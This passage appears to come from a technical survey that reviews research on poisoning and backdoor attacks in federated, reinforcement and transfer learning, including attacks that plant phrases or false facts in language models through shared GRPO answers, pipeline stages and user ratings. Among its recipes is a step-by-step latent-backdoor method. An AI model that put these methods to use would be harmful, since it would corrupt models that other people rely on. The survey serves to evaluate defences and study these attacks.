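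Clipping combined with noise worked better. In rounds of 1,000 clients, the attack remained effective only if at least 50 were malicious. For five of the ten trigger phrases tested, the backdoored model was further from the shared model than the clipping bound allowed. Settings strict enough to stop the attack completely also seriously reduced ordinary accuracy. However, these tests measured the model after only one round, so they don't show what clipped updates could achieve over hundreds of rounds.

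### How many phones could an attacker control?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), two of whose four authors worked at Google, challenged the assumptions behind much of the poisoning literature. Earlier studies of untargeted attacks, which try to lower accuracy on all inputs, typically simulated 50 to 100 clients and gave the attacker control of 20 to 50% of them. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach 25%.

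They propose much lower limits for cross-device systems. An attacker who only feeds bad data to a genuine app might control up to 0.1% of clients. An attacker who alters the updates has to break into the phone's software, so they set that limit at 0.01%. These figures come from published surveys and expert discussions, not from a count of compromised phones.

They support the figures with an argument about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, but would also have to get past their security, avoid anti-malware services and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone with that much access to people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

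Their cross-device simulations had between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 in each round. With plain averaging, the paper's introduction reports these accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
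| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain. A later section of the paper gives a starting accuracy of 82.3% and reports that data poisoning lowers it by about 5 points and model poisoning by about 2, which reverses the earlier ranking of the two attacks.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. This conclusion fits the data-poisoning results better than the model-poisoning ones. They also argue that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a real service, and two figures in the last column are below 78%.

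The way they score the attacks may also make plain averaging look more robust than it is. They record the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, but their attacker can multiply its update by an enormous number, and they explain that one such update stops all further learning. The score would then mostly reflect how far training had got before the server first chose a malicious client. In a system like Gboard's in 2019, with around 300 phones in each round, the server would first choose a phone belonging to an attacker with 0.01% of the phones after about 33 of the 3,000 rounds, on average.

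Their results for norm bounding are more convincing. With norm bounding, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum (which picks several updates by Krum's method and averages them), no attack within the proposed ceilings reduced accuracy by more than about 1 point. In most settings, this held even when 1% of clients were malicious. In a 5,000-round test where 0.1% of clients poisoned their updates throughout, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm bounding and did not fall with the other two rules.

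Norm bounding needs barely more computation than averaging, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates. With no attack, norm bounding also matched averaging's accuracy on CIFAR10 with heterogeneous data, at 86.6%, while Krum reached 46.9% and the certified method CRFL reached 64.1%.

All of these experiments used untargeted attacks. Honest clients tend to undo that kind of damage, because their own data contain the inputs on which the model has got worse. Few honest clients, if any, have examples of a backdoor's trigger, so their training does much less to remove a backdoor. The finding that norm bounding is enough therefore does not contradict the result with eight malicious clients out of 80,000, where the attacker planted a backdoor and faced no norm bound.

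For cross-silo systems, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning had no effect even on plain averaging. They dismissed model poisoning without testing it, arguing that an outsider would have to break into a bank's or hospital's professionally maintained systems and stay there unnoticed, and that a member that cheated would risk breach of contract or prosecution.

### Independent malware and fake clients

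In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) dispute the claim that plain averaging protects real systems. In many earlier attacks, malicious clients share information and send nearly identical updates, which would require a large network of centrally controlled phones. In XFED, each infected phone works alone. It computes an honest update, then shifts it in a harmful direction by an amount it estimates from how much the shared model has recently changed between rounds.

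XFED is another untargeted attack. With 20% of the clients malicious and a model that reads handwritten digits, it cost the following numbers of percentage points. The last two columns show MPAF and PoisonedFL, earlier attacks that use fake clients instead of infected phones:

| Aggregation rule or defence | Accuracy without attack | Loss from XFED | Loss from MPAF | Loss from PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
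| Plain averaging | 95.0% | 81.4 | 84.9 | 83.6 |
| Median | 94.6% | 12.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 15.2 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% | 12.5 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 79.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| FLTrust | 95.5% | 7.4 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

FLAME groups similar updates, clips them and adds noise. It failed almost completely against XFED, while the simpler median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum limited the loss to 15 points or less. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small trusted dataset and judges the clients' updates against the result. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust where such data are available, but its performance depends on how well the trusted data match the clients' data. On shopping records, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as they made the mix of categories in the trusted set more uneven.

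These results do not settle the dispute with Shejwalkar and colleagues. Most of the XFED experiments simulate cross-silo systems, where few people expect an attacker to control a fifth of the members. The cross-device tests had 50,000 clients, but 20% of them were again malicious by default. When Mouri and colleagues varied the share on the digit task, the lowest they tried was 1%, still a hundred times the proposed ceiling for model poisoning. Their main comparison covers ten rules and defences but leaves out plain norm bounding.

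Some researchers argue that malware could reach a large share of phones, and describe a hypothetical attack on Gboard in which the malware detects federated training and rewrites the updates. As precedents they cite Triada, which took control of Android phones, and Joker, which hid in apps and stole data. These cases show that malware can spread without users noticing, but not that anyone has used it to tamper with federated learning or could infect 200 million phones running Gboard.

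An attacker who uses fake clients doesn't need to infect anyone's phone, but as Mouri and colleagues note, the fakes still have to pass client verification, such as attestation. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude fake clients from their analysis, arguing that a provider that lets in millions of fake accounts should fix its attestation before adopting federated learning. Their argument is reasonable for emulators but weaker for content farms.

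### Unequal tests

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, complain that studies use different datasets, attack settings and measures, which makes it hard to compare methods or judge their relevance to real systems. To reduce this problem, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of critical survey), built a benchmark called FLPoison. FLPoison puts 15 attacks and 17 defences into one code base and tests them with three versions of federated training and several levels of heterogeneity.

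They object that developers usually test a defence against only a few attacks, and that research on data poisoning and on model poisoning has developed separately. A defence that has performed well against one may never have been tested against the other. Of the 15 attacks, eight are model poisoning, two are data poisoning, and five combine the two. Model replacement is one of the combined attacks because the attacker trains on backdoored examples and scales the result.

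FLPoison's survey of attacks explains why some published defences look stronger than they are. The simplest attacks send random noise or reverse the sign of an honest update, and rules such as Krum and the median handle these well. Later attacks exploit gaps in these rules. Inner product manipulation works because many robust rules guarantee that the output is close to the honest mean, but not that it points the same way. If the honest mean is 0.1 and the output is −0.1, the two are close, but the model moves in the wrong direction. Another attack, "A little is enough", makes small changes that stay within the normal variation among honest updates.

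Six of the benchmark's eight model-poisoning attacks use information about other clients' updates. Under secure aggregation, a phone can't see any other phone's update, although phones controlled by the same attacker can share theirs. It makes sense to test a defence against a well-informed attacker, but the resulting success rate is weak evidence of what one infected phone could do.

### Distributed backdoors re-examined

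An unfair comparison misled a whole line of research that began with the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), introduced in 2020. DBA divides its trigger, a small pattern of pixels, into four pieces. Four malicious clients each train on images containing a different piece, and the shared model then responds to the whole pattern. The original paper reported that this was more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect than one attacker using the whole pattern. Many researchers built on the idea, and others used DBA as a standard test of their defences.

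Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in another systematization, *SoK*, point out that the comparison split the trigger and replaced one attacker with four at the same time. They reviewed nineteen studies of distributed backdoors and related attacks by several clients, and found none that tested the same attackers with both the split trigger and the whole one. Twelve of the nineteen did not measure whether the backdoor persisted after the attack stopped.

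They then ran the missing comparison in 875 simulated training runs (20 of the 510 in the main experiment did not finish). Most runs had 100 clients, of which the server chose ten per round. The attack came from one client using the whole trigger, four clients each using the whole trigger, or four clients each using one piece of it. The clients, data and selection order stayed the same, so any difference came from the number of attackers or from splitting the trigger.

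Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every repetition of every configuration, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the configuration. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when the split and unsplit versions were tuned equally well.

They also reconstructed part of the original DBA experiment, in which attackers scale their updates and take turns. After 100 further rounds with only honest clients, the split attack retained 8.5 points more success than a single attacker who had sent one poisoned update, which reproduces the reported advantage. But four attackers who each used the whole trigger retained 22.8 points more than the single attacker, and one attacker who sent four poisoned updates came within 6.1 points of those four. The apparent advantage of splitting therefore came mostly from sending four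 poisoned updates instead of one.

Splitting the trigger can help if the pieces are far apart. On CIFAR-10, with DBA's usual compact pattern, the split trigger did 9.6 points worse than the whole one after 100 honest rounds. With the pieces in the four corners of the image, it did 16.6 points better.

Splitting the trigger also changes what the model learns. In models trained on the separate pieces, the best single piece alone achieved a median of 86% of the whole trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues checked fifteen papers that had used DBA as a test, and none had measured whether individual pieces still worked. In their own repair experiments, no piece kept working after the whole trigger had failed, but they tried only three repair methods.

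*BackFed*, the benchmark suite from the first section, had already raised doubts about DBA. According to Lian and colleagues, it gave split and whole triggers the same share of malicious clients and found the split version weaker. BackFed attributed this to random client selection, which breaks up the group of attackers. The original DBA image experiments avoided this problem by forcing all the attackers into every round of their repeated attacks, which an attacker on a real phone network can't do.

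The new experiments also show that norm bounding can fail to stop a backdoor, which the untargeted tests could not reveal. On CIFAR-10, clipping with a little noise lowered ordinary accuracy by less than 1 point, but the backdoor still worked on 71.5% of images with the whole trigger and 60.7% of those with the split trigger. Multi-Krum reduced these figures to 9.4% and 3.0%. On handwritten digits, clipping and noise were enough to keep both below 1%.

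The malicious clients in these defence tests did not scale up their updates, which may explain why clipping did so little on CIFAR-10. They relied on repetition instead, with four of the 100 clients getting about 80 turns between them over 200 rounds. Clipping also left this slower attack possible in the example with ten clients and a cap of 1. The attackers made up 4% of the clients, 40 times the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for data poisoning. They also trained for three times as many passes over their data as honest clients did, which a genuine app would not allow.

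Lian and colleagues tested only pixel patterns in image classifiers, so their results may not carry over to trigger phrases on a keyboard. They repeated each configuration only five times, and designed 365 of the runs after seeing the main results. They had to redo every CIFAR-10 run that used a defence, because their first program mishandled some of the model's internal statistics.

### From simulated clients to a live fleet

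A simulation starts with the attacker already in place, but an attack's chance of success in a live system also depends on how many phones the attacker controls and how often the server chooses them.

A small percentage can describe very different amounts of effort. The figure of a billion Gboard installations covers many languages, while each model trains on a smaller group, such as the 0.8 to 16.6 million phones that Xu and colleagues estimated for theirs. At Shejwalkar and colleagues' price of $25 per phone, the ceilings would work out as follows:

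| Phones behind the model | 0.01% | 0.1% | Hardware cost of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 1 million | $25 million |
| 16.6 million | 1,660 | 16,600 | $415,000 |
| 0.8 million | 80 | 800 | $20,000 |

An attacker with a modest budget could therefore reach the data-poisoning ceiling for one of the smaller models, though not realistically for Gboard as a whole. These calculations exclude staff and running costs, and they do not show whether 800 phones could do any damage. In the untargeted tests, data poisoning at that share barely affected the models.

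Phones in a phone farm might also take part in training more often than ordinary phones, because they can be charging and online all day. Only about a quarter of the available phones contributed to the Japanese model described in the first section. If every phone in a farm contributed, the farm's share of the contributors would be about four times its share of the available phones.

Suppose the phones do get equal turns, 0.01% of them are malicious, and training lasts 3,000 rounds with 300 phones in each. The attacker then sends about 90 of the 900,000 updates. One of these could be enough for model replacement if it came late in training and update size were not capped, but a cap would limit each to little more influence than an ordinary update. Lian and colleagues' attackers had a similar number of turns but sent 4% of all updates. None of the experiments above shows a backdoor attack succeeding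 with 0.01% of updates and a cap in place.

How long a backdoor has to last depends on when the operator releases the model. Users of Google's 2019 system never saw a model in training, so a backdoor had to survive from the attacker's last turn until training ended. The attacker could not choose when that turn came. Nobody knows whether the backdoors in the twelve studies that did not measure persistence would have lasted that long.

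An operator could measure some of this directly by having a known number of its own phones train on a harmless invented phrase and checking after each round whether the model had learned it. The test would show how much influence that many phones have under the system's real selection, clipping and noise, but not how many phones an attacker already controls.

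## Experiments on reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data

The simulated clients in the previous section held fixed sets of images or sentences. In federated reinforcement learning, each client (usually called an agent) downloads the current policy, uses it to act, and trains on the resulting trajectories. An attacker who changes the policy in one round therefore also changes the data that honest agents collect in the next.

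### Why a trajectory needs a version number

A trajectory depends on the policy that chose the actions, the environment that responded to them and the reward signal that scored them, so a provenance record has to cover all three.

A keyboard log might contain 1,000 suggestions made after "see you". The app offered "soon" 900 times, and users tapped it 270 times, or 30%. It offered "later" 100 times, and users tapped it 60 times, or 60%. If the policy picked "later" at random one time in ten, the keyboard should probably offer it more often. But if the policy offered "later" only in the mornings, when people were about to meet the same day, the 60% is weak evidence about evenings. Unless the log includes the time of day, the entries look the same in both cases, and an engineer needs the policy version to tell the cases apart.

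Training can also require knowing which version of the policy produced each entry. If the old policy offered "later" 10% of the time and the new one offers it 50% of the time, a common correction counts each "later" entry five times. Calculating that factor requires the old policy or a record of its probabilities. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) mentions LlamaRL, a system that makes this kind of correction because some of its machines generate text while others update the model.

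On a phone, the local store may hold suggestions from several releases. The server has a record of which policy it sent out for the current round, but not of which earlier version produced each stored entry, unless the app recorded it. Each entry also needs a version for the reward definition. If the company stops counting taps on suggestions that the user immediately deletes, a reward of 1 means something different in old entries than in new ones.

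Even a log with all of these versions may be wrong about what happened, because a device does not always carry out the action its policy chose. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) is a theoretical study of a team in which compromised agents can secretly replace their own part of a joint plan. The learner observes the plans, the rewards and the resulting states, but not the actions the agents took. Sun and Wang prove that no algorithm can certify a policy as secure from this information alone.

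The proof uses two situations that produce identical logs. In a simple version, plans A and B both currently earn 5 points. In one situation the attacker could reduce only plan A's reward to 0, and in the other only plan B's. Until the attacker uses this ability, no one can tell from the logs which plan is safe. Recording the executed actions would expose past tampering, but not damage the attacker could do later.

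### False rewards from a few agents

*Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) describes an early attack on federated reinforcement learning in which the attacker controls a few agents and can falsify their rewards. The attacker sees its own agents' data and the shared policy, but not the other agents' data or updates, and it does not know in advance how the environment works. The server receives only the models that agents submit.

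Ma and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy a networked device that takes part in training and feed false signals to its sensors. In principle, the device could run genuine software throughout, so it would pass attestation, and a signed log of the trajectory would preserve the false rewards.

The attacker finds the change to the rewards that would most reduce the agent's training objective, and applies it within a fixed limit on its total size, called the attack budget. Some algorithms also train a critic, a second model that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. Against these, the attacker trains one critic on the true rewards to guide the attack, and another on the false rewards to send to the server.

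The agents all learned the same simulated task, such as balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) or making a two-legged figure run (Half Cheetah). The server averaged their models over 200 rounds. With a budget of 1, one attacker could disrupt a system of at most three or four agents, depending on the task, so the attacker made up at least a quarter of the agents. With a budget of 100, one attacker could disrupt a system of 100.

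The larger budget allows very crude tampering. Spread evenly over an episode of 300 steps, a budget of 1 changes each reward by about 0.06, and a budget of 100 changes it by about 5.8. A step in Cart Pole normally earns 1 point, so a simple check on the range of rewards would catch the larger attack, but only the attacker can see the rewards.

Ma and colleagues propose a defence in which the server runs each submitted policy for ten test episodes and weights it by its average reward. If an honest policy scores 300 and a poisoned one scores 100, they get weights of 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 0.5 each. In tests with two agents and a small attack budget, the defence improved the poisoned system's performance, but not to the level of clean training, and the system remained vulnerable in the Half Cheetah task.

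The credit rule requires access to each agent's policy, so it can't be combined with secure aggregation. It would also miss a backdoor that appears only in states the test episodes don't reach. As written, the formula fails when rewards can be negative. For example, average scores of 200 and −50 would produce weights of 1.33 and −0.33.

### A vote among separately trained groups

Two years later, *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) introduced a stronger attack and a defence with a guarantee. The attack is a form of model poisoning. Like the inner product manipulation mentioned in the previous section, it is meant to turn the combined update in the wrong direction rather than move it as far as possible. For a policy with two weights, suppose the honest combined update is (1, 0). Changing it to (3, 0) moves it by 2, but the policy still improves in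 the intended direction. Changing it to (0, 1) moves it by only 1.41 but turns it by 90 degrees.

The Normalized attack is so named because it compares updates after scaling them to the same length. It first searches for a harmful direction, then for the update size that best gets past the aggregation rule. By default, the attacker knows the aggregation rule and every agent's update, and controls 9 of the 30 agents.

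The attack defeated FedPG-BR, an aggregation rule designed for federated reinforcement learning. FedPG-BR discards updates that differ too much from the median in direction or size, and combines the rest with an update that the server computes from its own trajectories. In Cart Pole, the attack reduced the reward from 500 to 101.4. An attacker who knew only its own agents' updates still reduced it to 242.6. In Lunar Lander, the reward of a system using the median fell from 219.3 to −33.3.

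The defence trains several policies instead of one. The server hashes each agent's identity number (converts it to a scrambled but repeatable value) and uses the result to assign the agent to a group. Each group trains its own policy, and the finished system chooses each action by a vote among all the policies. The groups never share updates, so a malicious agent can corrupt only its own group's policy.

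If x is the most popular action before the attack and y the second most popular, with v(x) and v(y) votes, the result is safe from up to

n′ = (v(x) − v(y) − t)/2, rounded down

malicious agents, where t is 1 if a tie would go to y and 0 otherwise. Suppose nine groups vote 6 to 3 for "soon" over "later". The formula gives 1 in either case. A malicious agent can at worst flip the vote of its group, so one leaves "soon" ahead by 5 to 4, while two in different groups reverse the result to 4 to 5. A unanimous vote of nine withstands four malicious agents.

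For actions on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle, the system takes the geometric median of the groups' choices (the point with the smallest total distance to them). An attack can then move the result by at most

2w(K − n′)/(K − 2n′)

where K is the number of groups, n′ the number of malicious agents, and w the largest distance between any group's choice and the combined choice before the attack. With nine groups and w equal to 5 degrees, one malicious agent could shift the angle by up to 11.4 degrees and four could shift it by up to 50.

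The guarantee for votes holds whatever aggregation rule the groups use, even a plain average under secure aggregation. But its limit is on the number of malicious agents, not their share of the population. With nine groups of a million phones each, it covers at most four malicious phones. It also applies to one state at a time. Two policies that differ at a single step can reach different states afterwards, so the whole trajectory is safe only if the winning margin is large enough at every step.

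With the ensemble, FedPG-BR kept its full reward of 500 in Cart Pole under the Normalized attack. In Inverted Pendulum, where agents acting at random had reduced the trimmed mean's reward to 152.7, the ensemble scored 1,000, the same as plain averaging without an attack. But these tests had nine malicious agents and only five groups, and a vote among five groups is guaranteed to withstand at most two corrupted votes. If agents are assigned to groups at random, nine attackers will land in at least three of the five groups more than 99% of the time. The theorem therefore does not explain the good results. The robust rule within each group must have contributed, because the ensemble remained vulnerable when the groups used plain averaging.

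An operator of phones would also have trouble forming the groups, because the method needs lasting identities, which cross-device systems deliberately avoid keeping. An attacker who can register new identities can place one in every group. Each device has to run every policy each time it acts.

Both this study and the one by Ma and colleagues rely on small simulated control problems that researchers use to compare algorithms. Every agent faces the same physics. Fang and colleagues tested differences between agents only by adding a little random noise to the rewards, which is a much smaller difference than that between a nurse's typing and a teenager's. A server can also run a submitted policy in a simulator any number of times, but it can measure a keyboard policy's reward only by showing suggestions to people.

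### Language models that train on each other's answers

Some developers now train language models with reinforcement learning across many independent machines. Blagoev and colleagues study a design in which the machines, called nodes, share the text they generate instead of gradients or model updates. Each node keeps its own model and trains it on the text from all the nodes.

The method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a fixed rule gives each answer a reward of 1 if it has the right result in the right format, and 0 otherwise. Every answer then gets a score, known as its advantage:

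advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

If six of twelve answers are right, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right answer scores +1 and each wrong one −1. Training makes every word of a high-scoring answer more likely. Because the phrase "All hail to the thief" doesn't affect the reward, an attacker can begin every right answer with it, and the models will learn it along with the arithmetic.

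Blagoev and colleagues tested this with four nodes, one of them malicious, and models of 1.5 billion weights. Within 20 iterations, over 60% of the honest nodes' answers contained the attacker's content. If the attacker poisoned everything it sent, honest nodes were by then producing nearly two thirds of the poisoned answers (45% of all answers, against the attacker's 25%). A log of who sent each answer would therefore trace most of the poisoned ones to honest nodes. To find the original source, an investigator would need to know which version of each model wrote each answer and what that version had trained on.

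In one arrangement, each node chooses its own questions and writes all twelve answers to each one. An attacker then benefits from getting some answers wrong on purpose, because if all twelve are right, none is above average and the models learn nothing from them. If a share p of the answers is right and poisoned and the rest are gibberish, the total push towards the poison is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is greatest when p is one half. In this arrangement, the attack worked almost as well when attackers were a smaller share of the nodes, but it failed at very low shares when all nodes answered the same questions.

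Withholding the correct answers from the nodes did not help, because the attacker generated several solutions to each question and assumed that the most common result was right.

Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. In the first, each node runs incoming text through its own model and rejects any answer containing a word that was not among the model's 50 most likely predictions at that point. In the second, a separate language model with 14 billion parameters checks whether an answer is correct and free of malicious content.

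| What the attacker adds | Effect without a defence | Likeliest-word check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In almost 100% of honest nodes' answers | Stops it | Stops it |
| An import of the attacker's code library | In over 50% | Stops it | Stops it |
| The claim that 2 and 2 make 5 | In about 90% | Does not stop it | Works until about iteration 50, then the models unlearn it |
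| Needlessly long reasoning | Answers more than double in length | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

The word check works only if all nodes hold identical weights. It misses the false sum because a small model may rank "5" among its 50 choices after "2+2=", and it misses the long answers because the attacker obtained them from the model being trained. The judge accepted only about 75% of good honest answers. A larger judge, with 32 billion weights, accepted 96% of them but also let through 37% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase. None of the attackers tried to get around the defences, for example by adding text designed to mislead the judge.

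A record of policy versions would allow a stricter check. If a node publishes the model version, question, sampling settings and random seed, another node can regenerate the answer and compare the two word for word, provided all machines do their arithmetic in exactly the same way. Blagoev and colleagues describe this check but did not build it. Someone other than the node would have to choose the seed. Their attacker got long answers by generating 80 for each question and submitting the longest correct one, and a node that chose its own seed could do the same and still pass.

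The experiments ran on data-centre processors and used school mathematics and programming problems, so they provide more evidence about the training method than about phones. In 2025, Blagoev and colleagues knew of a few test deployments of such systems, but none that paid participants.

Another form of decentralised training splits a large model into consecutive stages and places each on a different participant's machine. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls one intermediate stage, but not the dataset or the rest of the model. The attacker still planted a backdoor, which worked in 60% of cases even after further safety training. Because the attack doesn't depend on the dataset, even a perfect record of the training data would not reveal it.

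### The same algorithm in a trusted data centre

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) claims that GRPO is "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". Preference data record which of two answers a person liked better. When GRPO runs in a central pipeline, the developer's own model generates the answers and a fixed rule scores them, so there are no outside preference labels to corrupt.

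This does not contradict the attack by Blagoev and colleagues. Sanderson and colleagues cite that attack but set it aside because they assume a trusted provider runs all the computation. Whether GRPO is safe from this kind of poisoning depends on who writes the answers. Sanderson and colleagues also don't test their argument, which applies only to tasks where a rule can check the result. No rule can check whether a keyboard was right to suggest "soon", so the keyboard has to rely on what its users do.

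Their experiments concern pipelines that do use preference data. Such a pipeline first trains a model on example answers and then on preferences. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, poisoning up to 4% of the examples in which the model should refuse a harmful request had no effect once clean preference training had followed. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave an attack success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs gave 100%. (The percentages refer to different datasets, so equal totals don't mean equal numbers of poisoned examples.)

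A test after clean preference training would have found no backdoor, even though the first stage had left an effect that later poisoning could build on. An auditor would therefore need training records from every stage.

### Poisoning through likes and dislikes

Users who can only write prompts and rate the replies can also poison a model that trains on their ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who wanted to teach a model that an invented animal called a wag exists. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, to state either that wags live in Africa or that no such species exists. The attacker then upvotes the answer that wags live in Africa and downvotes the answer that they don't exist. The developer later trains the model on these ratings and those of ordinary users.

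The main experiments used a 7-billion-weight model and 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. The figure was 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a wag?" to its prompts. Guessing would produce about 50%, so the simpler attack may have left the model closer to guessing than to consistently choosing the false statement.

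The results on open questions were mixed. After an attack that promoted insecure code, 60% of the model's programs omitted a standard security check on web connections. False facts usually did not appear in free text. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings, only 16% of open answers repeated the falsehood. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already does sometimes than to teach it a new fact. The effect was much weaker with a second training method, which learns from pairs of answers, at 11% in the two-option test and 5% in open answers.

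Ratings from other users did little to weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose a false financial headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before poisoning. This is probably because the attacker's ratings all push in the same direction, while ordinary ratings are about other things. A federated system that clips each phone's update would limit the effect of a hundred ratings from one phone, but the experiments used central training and did not test this.

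All the feedback was simulated, and Hillel and colleagues point out that commercial services may have safeguards they could not examine. The attack would be hard to detect from a provenance log because every entry would be true: the model did write the answer, and the user did upvote it. Someone reading the log could still notice the strange prompts about coin flips, but not if the prompts stayed on users' phones.

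### When the released model changes its own data

A model can also cause data to shift without any attack. *Performative Federated Learning* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2023) studies federated systems in which the deployed model changes clients' data, by different amounts for different clients. It builds on the theory of performative prediction, in which a prediction influences what it predicts.

Consider a keyboard model with one weight, θ, its estimate of how often out of 100 people write "soon" after "see you". Half of the users ignore suggestions and never write "soon". The other half write it 30 times unprompted, plus half a time for every point of θ, because a higher estimate makes the keyboard offer the word more often. Each new release sets θ to the average of the latest data:

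next θ = (0 + 30 + 0.5θ)/2 = 15 + 0.25θ

Starting from 0, θ is 15, 18.75 and 19.69 in successive releases, and it settles at 20. Retraining then changes nothing, so 20 is a performatively stable point. If the second group responded six times as strongly, the formula would be 15 + 1.5θ, and θ would keep rising until everyone in that group wrote "soon" every time. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar result for a more complex problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if every client's sensitivity to the model is below a threshold.

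A stable model need not be the best one. At θ = 20, the first group writes "soon" 0 times and the second 40 times, so the estimate is off by 20 for both, and the mean squared error is 400. At θ = 12, the second group writes it 36 times, the errors are 12 and 24, and the mean squared error is 360. Ordinary retraining would not stay at 12, because the average of the data there is 18. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *ProFL* to the earlier federated approach, whose stable point may be far from the optimum. Their algorithm aims for the optimum directly and also tries to limit the effect of noisy or contaminated client data. Doing both is useful because an operator who sees the data shift may not know whether the model or an attacker caused it.

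At the stable point, the second group writes "soon" 40 times, ten of them because of the keyboard. Engineers can't tell which ten from the text alone. If the app had recorded which version was running and what it suggested, they could compare people's typing under different releases. They could also measure the difference directly by keeping a small group of users on a fixed older model or giving them no suggestions.

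## Experiments on transfer learning, where faults travel with the weights

Transfer learning can carry the effects of training both to and from a device. A phone that downloads a base model receives the results of training it had no part in, including any fault someone planted earlier. If the phone then trains an adapter and uploads it, the adapter carries the effects of the phone's own data to the aggregator or other devices. In both cases, only the weights move, and the text, images and logs used to train them stay where they were.

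### The latent backdoor

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) showed that a base model can carry a backdoor that does nothing until someone adapts the model. For example, an attacker might publish a model that recognises celebrities, and a company might download it, train it to recognise its employees and use it to control a door. Anyone who showed the camera the attacker's pattern could then pass for one particular employee, even though the published model had no category for her and the company's training photos were all genuine.

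The attack exploits the usual way of adapting an image classifier. The early layers turn a photo into features, a list of numbers that describes it, and the last layer attaches a name to them. A developer with few photos typically copies every layer but the last, freezes most of the copies and trains a new last layer. The attacker therefore ties the backdoor to the features instead of the name:

1. Retrain the base model with a temporary last layer that includes the target employee, using a few photos of her and many of other people.
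2. Compute a small pattern that gives any photo features similar to hers at a chosen layer.
3. Adjust the weights to strengthen that similarity without losing accuracy, by minimising the ordinary loss plus λ times the distance between the features of photos with the pattern and her features. (λ sets how much the second goal counts.)
4. Put the original last layer back, which removes her category.
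5. Publish the model, with advice to freeze the layers that contain the backdoor.

When the company trains its new last layer on photos of the employee, that layer learns to associate her name with her features, and therefore with the pattern. The attacker needs no access to the company's data or training.

Yao and colleagues tested four tasks, with a square pattern that covered 4% of the image:

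| Task after adaptation | Attack success with 3 to 50 images of the target | Attack success with one image | Accuracy from the infected base model | Accuracy from a clean one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| US traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

They say the infected and clean versions have comparable accuracy, which is true for three of the tasks. The infected face model was 5.6 points less accurate, but a company would notice only if it had a clean version to compare it with.

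The attack also worked with images from outside the test datasets. Using smartphone photos of real stop signs, it succeeded 100% of the time against a model later adapted to US signs. In another test, the attacker planted backdoors for nine politicians at once, in case one of them became president and was added to a security system. The success rate was 60%, compared with almost 100% for up to three targets.

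The company would find nothing wrong in a complete record of its own training data. Testing the base model wouldn't help either, because it has no output for the target. Neural Cleanse, a detector that works backwards from each output category to a possible trigger, can't do this for a category that doesn't exist yet. It could run on the adapted face model, but it reconstructed a pattern quite unlike the real trigger.

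### What survives further training

Yao and colleagues found that retraining more of the model was the one defence that worked. In a 16-layer face model with the backdoor at layer 14, the attack success rate fell to 0% if the company also retrained earlier layers. However, a company with few photos loses accuracy when it trains many layers, and it doesn't know which layer the backdoor is at. Yao and colleagues couldn't plant an effective backdoor much earlier in the network, but expected that an attacker with more data and computing power might.

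Their result therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning removes backdoors in general. In the language-model experiments by Ersoy and colleagues and by Sanderson and colleagues, described in the previous section, the effects of an attack persisted after further training. Whether a fault survives depends on where it is in the model and what the later training changes.

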